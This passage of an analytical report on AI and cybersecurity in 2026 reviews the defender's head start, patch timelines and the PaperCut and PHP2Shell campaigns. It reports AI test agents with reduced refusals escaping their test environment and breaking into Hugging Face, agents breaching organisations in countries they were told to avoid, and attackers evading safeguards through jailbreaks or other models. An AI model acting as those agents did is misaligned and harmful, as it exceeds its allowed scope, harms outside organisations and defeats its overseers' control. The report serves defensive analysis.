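| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible. |
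| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly. |

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the activity inside OpenAI's own network. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face did so before OpenAI knew that its models had attacked anyone. OpenAI has since conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals. The decision of 27 June looks like the worst miss, because staff knew that a test was behaving strangely and let it continue.

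Neither company could easily have solved the case alone. Hugging Face had detailed records of an attack by an unknown party, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not where they had ended up. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. In its investigation, it had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same account on the outside service.

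Cooperation went fairly smoothly after that. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem, admitted the company to Trusted Access for Cyber, and reported the flaws its models had used in another company's software so that the maker could fix them. It also notified the owners of other services where the agents had used people's accounts. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done in both networks, while METR and Redwood Research, which study how AI models behave, agreed to assess why the models had done it. Because the reviewers depended on OpenAI for access, they sensibly promised to publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives put heavy pressure on OpenAI to publish its own review as well, which it later did.

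Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the cause. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record expects the case to raise questions about liability. Delangue's goodwill is a poor basis for any general rule, because a company that lost customers or had to shut down for a week would want compensation whatever the developer had intended.

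The public disclosure also prompted other developers to look for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April, according to PBS. By September it had disclosed a fourth. Two of the first three organisations had not noticed, so developers can't count on victims to tell them when a test has gone wrong, even though Hugging Face in effect did so for OpenAI.

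### When safeguards refuse the investigator

Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI, which sorted its security alerts and connected related ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff then gave AI agents the full log of more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

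Hugging Face's staff had first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Fortune (2026) reported that the models came from a leading US company, which Hugging Face did not name. A log of an attack consists largely of the attacker's own commands, so a filter that searches for attack material can block an investigator's request as well as an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, so it did not have to send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to another company.

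At the time, Hugging Face did not know what model had powered the attack, but said the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". This turned out to be true because OpenAI itself had reduced the models' refusals for the test.

The developers' main answer is verified access, which lowers refusals for approved defenders. It helps only those who apply before they need it. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its basic tier in two days. OpenAI accepted Hugging Face into its programme only after the emergency. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now advises companies to get approval in advance and practise with the model on their own logs and alerts.

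Developers could also refuse fewer investigators by having the filters give more weight to what the model is about to produce and less to what the user has pasted in. An investigator wants a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, which would be of little use to an attacker, while exploit code would be very useful to one. Some ambiguity would remain, because an attacker could ask a model to explain why an attack had failed, but that is a much narrower problem than blocking every log that contains an attack.

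Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready to run on one's own machines before an incident. That is good advice for a company with plenty of AI hardware, but a hospital could more realistically hire an incident-response firm that keeps such a model for all its clients. Running the model locally also lets investigators cut it off from the internet. Meserole warns against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent that reads an intruder's commands alongside live credentials already has the first two, so investigators should keep it offline.

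The incident quickly led to a policy dispute. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to. His argument is hard to rebut for reading logs and repairing code, but much weaker for writing exploits, where the restricted models have been well ahead. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and reported the problem to the companies concerned.

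The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) used the case to criticise the habit of treating American AI as good for US security and Chinese AI as bad for it, since an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese one had helped defend it. Here it probably mattered less that the defending model was Chinese than that Hugging Face could download it.

### Cathedral and the limits of research permission

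In early October the security start-up Cathedral reported through Anthropic's bug bounty that it had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral only months before, and it sells cyber services to the US government. Its researchers had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

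The two companies agree on that much. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report, Cathedral said its agents had found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages, including discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models. Cathedral presented this as a matter of national security and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

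Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it blocked the access the same day. It kept the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed the fixes, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

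Each company had a reason to present events in its own favour. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, as TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* notes. Alex Stamos, now security chief at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. His judgement carries some weight because he had publicly sided with Anthropic over the June suspension.

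The case tests how far permission to do research extends. A company that runs a bounty can let people attack its own systems but not a supplier's product, which may hold other customers' data. Yet real attackers go through suppliers, so a bounty that excludes suppliers' products will miss some of the most likely ways in. Cathedral did notify the suppliers, so they could repair the flaws for their other customers too. It would be sensible for a company and its main suppliers to agree in advance on what researchers may test.

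Permission to enter a system also does not imply permission to explore it. A researcher needs to see enough to prove that a flaw is serious, and the owner needs to know what the researcher saw. If Anthropic is right that Cathedral did not disclose all of its activity, that would be a serious breach, because the owner needs a full account to tell customers what was exposed. Researchers who use AI agents will find it harder to give that account from memory, because agents take many more steps than a person would. Bounty rules could reasonably require a log of every action the agents take and a point at which they must stop and ask.

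Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) mentions a similar case that ended more amicably. In July, researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal systems through flaws in its developer community, and OpenAI paid them a bounty. The article adds that insiders can also be a danger, since the FBI has been investigating an OpenAI engineer accused of secretly recording internal meetings.

### OpenAI's account of its own defence

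In August, Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face incident had shown that OpenAI underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. He described OpenAI's defence as having four parts.

- Models check changes to OpenAI's code, find vulnerabilities and help developers fix them before release. OpenAI tries to avoid simply producing more findings for people to check.
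- Models do the first triage on almost all security alerts. OpenAI is connecting more of them to limited automatic responses, while people keep the decisions with the biggest consequences.
- Models continually search OpenAI's systems for routes an attacker could take, such as wrong settings or accounts with too many permissions.
- OpenAI is spending heavily on basic protections, including network isolation, monitoring and safe patching, so that several independent controls would have to fail at once for something catastrophic to happen.

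The last of these is the most relevant to what went wrong in July. OpenAI's test environment had several protections, but agents could reach the internet mainly through one piece of supporting software, and they found flaws in it more than once. OpenAI's technical report therefore recommends using overlapping, independent controls and having agents continually try to break them, because ordinary changes to a system accidentally open new gaps.

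OpenAI also tested whether its product safeguards would have helped. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Testers have a reason to switch off a model's refusals when measuring its full ability, but they can keep running a reviewer that watches for attempts to leave the test environment. This would probably affect the measurement little.

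Faster triage of alerts would have helped less. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and responders found the cause, but the mistake was the advice to let the test continue. Incident response leaders also did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication with one another when they dealt with the outage in early July. OpenAI has since promised to centralise its incident response, and is separately reviewing how it handles models that misbehave during training and testing. For a test with the safeguards off, the most useful change might be a rule that any unexplained activity outside the test environment stops the run until someone has explained it.

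## How long defenders keep the better tools

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their strongest cyber models for vetted defenders to give them a head start over attackers, which Brockman calls the defender's window. Defenders are supposed to use it to fix the flaws that attackers will soon be able to find for themselves. For this to work, five things have to be true:

1. The restricted models stay ahead of whatever attackers can get.
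2. Attackers do not get hold of the restricted models.
3. Defenders turn their lead into fixes that people install.
4. Defenders and attackers tend to find the same flaws, so that each fix takes something away from attackers.
5. Defence holds up once both sides have equally good tools.

If attackers soon have equal tools, by whatever route, defenders have no lead to use. If the fixes come late, or remove flaws that attackers would never have found, defenders waste their lead. If attackers still win once the tools are equal, the lead only postpones the damage. Anthropic wrote in June that it hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders", so its case depends on all five conditions.

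### The lead over open-weight models

Open-weight models limit the head start most firmly, because nobody can withdraw a model once its files are public. In July, AISI estimated that they trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the July estimate on two comparisons. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI trusts the network result less, because it has few such networks and could not tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task.

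A lead of a few months matters a lot while models improve this fast. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lead of four to seven months means defenders' models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as attackers' models can. If it doubles every three months, they can handle tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long.

Measures of general ability give similar lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored as high. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and most other models were two to six months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months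 on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so public scores probably overstate open models' ability. Raschka's method also leaves out Mythos, which ordinary customers cannot buy, so vetted defenders have a longer lead than 64 days.

On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, which meant December at the earliest. In August Brockman described open-weight models as "only a few months behind the frontier". By 17 September CAISI had tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similarly capable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had staked a good deal on restricting its own models, so it had some reason to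 stress the danger. Although one model from one company is less than Anthropic had forecast, attackers need only one such model.

The first Glasswing partners had at most 163 days with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3, a roughly comparable open-weight model, was available. The organisations that joined on 2 June had at most 107 days. Those that applied through Anthropic's verification programme from 6 October had no head start over GLM-5.3, though they could get a newer version of Mythos.

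Supporters of restricted access can reply that the closed models have improved too. In AISI's December test on the Zero Energy network, OpenAI's models devised new attack techniques, which Help Net Security reports had not happened on any earlier AISI range. Open-weight models also seem weakest at the most dangerous work. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that closed models kept a clear advantage in the hardest operations, mainly because they work more reliably over long tasks and recover better from setbacks.

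Once an open-weight model can find a particular flaw, that flaw is at risk until someone fixes it, however much better the defenders' model has become. The lag between restricted and open-weight models is therefore the time defenders have to fix each flaw that the restricted models can find.

Hardware slows some attackers down. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that its recommended configuration has 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top on a general index, a much bigger gap than four months. But a petty criminal could still rent the larger model from a hosting company, and a state can buy the chips. Price is no obstacle either. By AISI's figures, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with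 GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Developers of open-weight models can remove some of a model's hacking ability before release. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, noticed that its models got better at exploiting flaws with more training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. It traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test that followed. The model received the source code and compiled program of software such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to exploit the flaw to run its own code. A version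 trained without these removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81%.

Moonshot ran this comparison itself, but few developers publish one. The reduction is small, and K3.1 Pro is still much better at this work than Kimi K3 was. Perhaps a model that codes this well can work out much of the rest. Moonshot's stated rule is that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer that follows this rule will not overtake the closed models, but it can stay three months behind them indefinitely. In October, China also proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding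 flaws. The draft could lengthen the lag if officials apply it to published weights.

### Leaks, jailbreaks and copies

Attackers might also get the restricted abilities by using a stolen or fraudulent account, jailbreaking a public model, or training a copy on a better model's answers. Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview in April, and some criminals use commercial models for work that the filters allow. There is very little public evidence on how often restricted models leak, so the assumption that attackers lack these abilities is the hardest for outsiders to check.

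A leak need not end the defenders' head start, however. The developer can close a misused account, though it cannot recover stolen weights. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may transfer only part of the skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in tests by the British and American governments in July, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best US models at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall.

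Most criminals have little reason to go to this trouble. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This is fair evidence that the restrictions on closed models keep some attackers out, though they protect less as open models improve.

The same comparison looks bad for defenders outside the access programmes. A small software maker with an ordinary account cannot get Fable 5.2 to write an exploit that would prove a flaw is serious, while an attacker with GLM-5.3 meets little resistance. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, writing for the security company Hacktron, complain that some closed models do worse on security work without openly refusing, so the user can't tell why. These defenders may already have worse tools than attackers,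 which is a strong argument for approving them faster.

### From a lead to installed fixes

Brockman says that after the Hugging Face incident, he asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check the security of his personal website. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour by changing settings in the hosting company's control panel, dropping an outdated code library and moving the site to another host. Brockman owns the whole site, so he didn't need anyone else's approval for the changes.

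Fixes for shared software take longer, and the maintainers of open-source projects had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw on the first day, checking takes 30 days, the maker uses the full 90 days of the usual disclosure period, and customers take another 45 to install the patch. The process lasts 165 days, two days longer than the first Glasswing partners' lead over GLM-5.3. If the maker needs only two weeks, the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws, the process lasts 89 days, well within that lead.

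But once a patch is public, attackers need not wait for a better model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but not yet shipped them to users, and the exploits required only one click from the victim. A lead in finding unknown flaws therefore does not give defenders a lead over attackers who work from published fixes.

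Companies that run their own code on their own servers largely avoid this problem. A bank that repairs its website installs the fix once, and outsiders never see the old and new versions side by side, so the head start is worth most to companies like these. Software makers whose customers have to install updates could shorten the time between a fix appearing in public code and the update reaching users. For an open-source project, that may mean keeping security fixes private until release day, which would make the project somewhat less open.

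### Whether attackers find the same flaws

If software has so many flaws that attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones, fixing a thousand of them does little to hinder an attacker. Researchers studied this overlap, called rediscovery, before AI models could find flaws well. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws and put the annual figure at 15% to 20%. The two collections are very different, since the first was secret and the second consisted of flaws that people had reported to software makers. Together, the studies suggest that if defenders fix 100 flaws, other people would have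 found between about six and twenty of them within a year.

AI probably raises that share, since many people now point similar models at the same code. The OpenSSH project maintains the program that administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers. In its August release notes, OpenSSH (2026) reported "a number of cases" in which an AI tool identified a security bug and a different researcher then found it independently. The project concluded that attackers, who do not report what they find, can probably discover these bugs too. For now it is releasing updates more often instead of saving fixes for the next planned version. OpenSSH gave no count, and the repeat discoveries came from researchers who reported them, so this is only an informed observation.

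Hacktron ran a small test of the same thing, using 15 flaws in Fider, an open-source web application. Two other companies' AI tools had found the flaws, and the maintainers had fixed them. Hacktron's engineers gave eight models the unfixed code, the same harness and no internet access, to see which flaws each would find again. Every fix appeared after the models' stated training cutoffs. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, but Hacktron called the gap narrow and closing fast. A vendor's test on one small application is limited evidence, but the design is good and others could repeat it on larger programs.

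Attackers also ignore most flaws. Hackaday (2026) reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 entries added to the CVE catalogue this year are on CISA's list of exploited flaws. So almost every fix removes a flaw that nobody is known to have attacked. The list understates the value of fixing, because it leaves out unnoticed attacks and flaws that defenders fixed in time. Still, a defender with limited staff should care which flaws attackers will find. It may be worth scanning with the cheap open-weight models that criminals can also run, as well as with the best model available, and first fixing whatever the cheap models find.

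### When both sides have equal tools

Defenders could keep a lasting advantage because software makers see their code first. A maker can run a model over new code before release and fix the flaws it finds, leaving attackers only those that remain. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing partners were already doing this with Mythos Preview. It also suggested using such models to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions researchers who also propose using AI to rewrite large codebases.

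Brockman also points to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers all possible inputs. Such proofs have long taken too much work for most software, but current models are very good at mathematics. OpenAI is also starting to train its models to write code with fewer flaws than people do.

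Each method has limits. Memory-safe languages would have prevented only a small share of curl's vulnerabilities this year. A proof covers only what is in the specification, which can omit the method an attacker uses. It also does not protect against a stolen password or a pump controller connected to the internet with its default login. Better new code does not help the town's fifteen-year-old control equipment.

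AI is also writing a great deal of new code. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warned that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications. If a company ships five times as much code with the same number of mistakes per line, its checks have to catch 80% of the mistakes to keep the total where it was. A company with good engineers may well manage that, but a person who asks a model for an app and publishes it the same evening probably runs no checks.

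*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) is more pessimistic about present defences. It argues that AI agents help attackers more than defenders, because defensive tools look for flaws in advance but are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold. It proposes that defenders train attacking agents and use them on their own systems first. Some defenders already do this, and it would narrow the attackers' advantage considerably. But defenders then have to close every serious route the agents find, because an attacker needs only one that is still open.

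Most of the evidence for a permanent advantage for defenders consists of developers' statements about what their models will make possible. The missing measurement is fairly simple in principle. Researchers would count the serious flaws found over a year or two in code that went through AI checks and in similar code that did not.

### Exposure to a single flaw

A simple formula shows how these premises depend on one another. Count the days from the moment a patch appears. If an organisation installs the patch on day *I* and attackers have a working exploit on day *X*, then its exposure to that flaw is

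*E* = max(0, *I* − *X*).

An organisation that installs the patch before the exploit exists has no exposure, so the result never falls below zero. *X* can be negative because attackers sometimes have an exploit before the patch. For illustration, a fast organisation might install patches in 2 days and a slow one in 45.

| Exploit ready | Fast organisation (2 days) | Slow organisation (45 days) |
|---|---|---|
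| 30 days after the patch | 0 days | 15 days |
| 1 day after the patch | 1 day | 44 days |
| 5 days before the patch | 7 days | 50 days |

When the time attackers need to exploit a published patch falls from 30 days to 1, the fast organisation is exposed for one more day and the slow one for 29 more. After that, attackers gain almost nothing by working faster on published patches, and nearly all the remaining exposure comes from the time organisations take to install them. The last row covers zero-days and cases like the unshipped Firefox fixes, where even a very quick organisation is exposed for a while and has to rely on other protections.

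Suppose defenders have a head start, and a restricted model finds a flaw 163 days before attackers' models could. Checking takes 30 days and the repair 14, so the patch comes out on day 44 and attackers have an exploit one day later. The fast organisation is exposed for 1 day and the slow one for 44, as in the table. If defenders had never looked, attackers would have found the flaw on day 163. If they then used it for 60 days before anyone noticed, and the maker took another 14 days to release a patch, the fast organisation would be exposed for 76 days and the slow one for 119. Finding the flaw early therefore saves each of them 75 days of exposure.

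That saving depends on attackers finding the flaw on their own. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected exposure without the early fix is 76*q* days for the fast organisation and 119*q* days for the slow one. The early fix is better for the fast organisation if *q* is above 1/76, or about 1.3%, and for the slow one if *q* is above 44/119, or about 37%. The older estimates of rediscovery, between 6% and 20% a year, fall between these thresholds, so on these numbers publishing the fix protects the bank and leaves the town worse off.

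The town's real threshold is lower than 37%, because attackers write exploits for only a small share of published flaws. AI is probably pushing *q* up. Reducing the time to install patches is more useful. If somebody helps the town install them in 10 days instead of 45, its threshold drops to about 11%. This supports pairing fixes with hands-on help, and the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figures.

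If ten such flaws a year affect the slow organisation and each leaves it exposed for 44 days, an average of 1.2 are open to attack on any given day. With forty a year, the average rises to 4.8 even if its staff can still install each patch in 45 days, and in practice the patches would start to queue.

### Published models of attack and defence

Well before 2026, researchers were modelling the offence-defence balance, meaning how the cost and success of attacking compare with those of defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, with attackers and defenders each finding any given flaw with the same probability, independently of one another, and defenders fixing all they find. If that probability is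 10%, attackers hold about 9 flaws that defenders have missed. The number rises to 25 at 50%, the worst point for defenders, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%.

This is the best theoretical support for a lasting defensive advantage, but it depends heavily on flaws getting fixed. If only half of the flaws that defenders find are fixed, attackers have about 38 usable flaws when each side finds half of all flaws, and 50 when each side finds 99%. The attackers' total never starts to fall in the defenders' favour. The example also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, while real programs gain new ones with every release.

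In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson built separate mathematical models of phishing, the discovery of flaws, and the race between patching and exploitation, then changed the inputs to represent better technology. Their approach treats AI as several changes with different effects. In the patching race, much depends on how quickly users install the patches that software makers release.

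The recent papers mostly treat unpatched flaws as a queue. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), new flaws join the queue and leave it when defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. The model represents AI as a single number that multiplies the speed of whatever it helps. In one worked case, flaws arrive at a rate of 5 per unit of time and the defence has 2.5 units of resources. If AI makes discovery and attacks four times faster and the defence stays the same, successful exploitation rises more than fourfold, to 13.23 per unit of time. The numbers are illustrative, but exploitation could plausibly grow by more than the speedup, because attackers have more chances to exploit flaws that stay unpatched longer.

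*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed stock of flaws. New flaws keep appearing, repair teams have limited capacity, triage gets worse when they are overloaded, and a break-in at one system can spread to others that trust it. Under these assumptions, faster discovery is not enough. Resilience depends on how much the organisation can repair, how well it identifies the flaws attackers will use, how much it can disconnect, and how little its systems depend on each other. This fits the experience of open-source maintainers this year fairly well.

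*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (October 2026) models the attackers interested in each flaw as a population that can grow for as long as the flaw stays unpatched, much as an infection spreads. In one scenario, defenders patch quickly enough but do not speed up their search for flaws, and they fall behind because the attackers' growth outpaces discovery. Defensive AI therefore has to speed up finding flaws as well as fixing them. A variant of the model in which attackers eventually lose interest is probably closer to reality for most flaws, given how few ever appear on CISA's list of exploited flaws.

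All of these results follow from assumed rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the balance uncertain and says it depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* outlines how an organisation could fit the paper's model to its own records. The two most useful numbers would be the actual values in the exposure formula: how long people take to install patches and how soon attackers have exploits.

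## What the attacks and patches of 2026 show

Few organisations publish how long they take to install patches, and attackers rarely reveal when they first had an exploit. But investigators have reconstructed several of this year's attacks in enough detail to put real dates into the exposure formula. These cases are also a better test than benchmark scores of whether defenders are gaining on attackers. If defenders are gaining, attackers should be getting into fewer organisations, or doing less once inside.

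### How one attacker got into 395 organisations

PaperCut makes software that schools, offices and libraries use to manage printing and charge for it. In late August it confirmed that someone was exploiting two new flaws, released emergency patches and urged customers to restrict access to the server from the internet, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026). Four days after PaperCut's 27 August advisory, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started work on the same flaws. GreyNoise (2026), a company that studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed what happened next almost to the minute.

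| Time (UTC) | What the attacker and the AI agents did |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | Downloaded the advisory and the software from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | Compared the two versions and developed exploits |
| 16:26 | Matched 1,005 possible target addresses to countries |
| 16:35 | Built a private test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
| 18:39 | Took over the first real server, in Australia |
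| 21:00 | Had full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Launched the campaign, entering 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Took over the last of the servers |

Hundreds of agents did most of this work. They ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the safeguards on OpenAI's models did not apply. The attacker was still involved, and the timeline shows that the software asked for permission to continue at one point. In two days the campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

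The attacker gained domain administrator rights, which give control of a whole Windows network, at only 12 of those organisations, or 3%. GreyNoise attributes the delays at other victims to the attacker not following up on all of them. In the first hour of the campaign, the agents gained these rights at 8 of 78 victims, and wherever they succeeded they took between 5 and 144 minutes. They also collected credentials from 280 of the 440 installations. The 12 is therefore closer to the number of networks the attacker had followed up on than to the number it could have taken over. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to use the rest or hand them to other criminals.

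AI mostly added speed and the ability to work in parallel. One attacker ran hundreds of break-ins at the same time, which would previously have taken a large team. The AI agents were given a list of 28 countries to avoid but still broke into organisations in several of them, including Russia and China.

Ordinary weaknesses also helped the attackers considerably. One of the three routes to full control used two flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched, and another worked because PaperCut was running with far more privileges than it needed. In at least one case, a Cloudflare firewall stopped the attack.

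In the exposure formula, *X* was about four days for this attacker. The advisory came out on a Thursday and the mass campaign began the following Tuesday, so an organisation that patched over the weekend escaped, but a school whose IT contractor visits once a fortnight probably did not. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 compromised installations. GreyNoise attributes that share to PaperCut's customer base, not to deliberate targeting. At one American high school, the attacker went from first entry to full control in seven minutes.

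### The PHP emergency

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose language is known. In October its maintainers fixed two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. The better-documented flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data. PHP then jumps to its clean-up code, which treats the half-built data as complete. An attacker who sends the right request at the right moment can run commands on the server without logging in.

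PHP's maintainers had seen signs of the problem in 2024, while fixing flaws found by an outside audit. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), which draws on the PHP Foundation's own post-mortem, nobody had found a way to attack it, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software. The developers could not agree on a fix, and the work stalled. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack, which its researcher had developed with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on the same day.

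That coincidence is good evidence that the flaw was rediscovered, since it had attracted little attention for two years. The repair took another 71 days. The Foundation called its handling a structural failure and is changing its rules so that a vote can settle such disputes. It is also very small for the job, with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Since July the security team had published 15 CVE entries and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

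Fastly's *PHP2Shell* lists several ways the release then went wrong. The CVE numbers leaked on 20 October, so the project brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. The next morning the company Chainguard released software containing the fix more than six hours early, which let attackers compare it with the old version. CJ Moses of Amazon wrote that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. Nobody knows how that attacker learned of them.

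Many organisations prepared for a catastrophe. The British NCSC told those who could not patch to take their systems offline. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so. So did Australia's signals agency, whose website carried its advice on the flaws. Cloudflare's chief executive counted thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions soon after it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

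Very few of those attempts succeeded. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none that worked by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The first proven success came on 24 October, when attackers ran commands on three decoy servers belonging to a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. Clubic's *PHP2Shell : des pirates ont réussi à exploiter les failles critiques de PHP* notes that the researcher had set the servers up to make attacks easier. CISA added both flaws to its KEV list on 26 October.

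The PHP flaw had real victims, but not many. The security company Dream found that Chinese attackers had taken control of 25 servers in a campaign that began on 23 October, and some of the servers belonged to organisations affiliated with the US government. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the attackers focused on Palo Alto Networks firewalls and combined the PHP flaw with a Linux flaw disclosed in May. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP, and their owners should never have left those pages open to the internet. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation. In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted to the month some had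 named "Black October".

### Why PHP escaped when PaperCut did not

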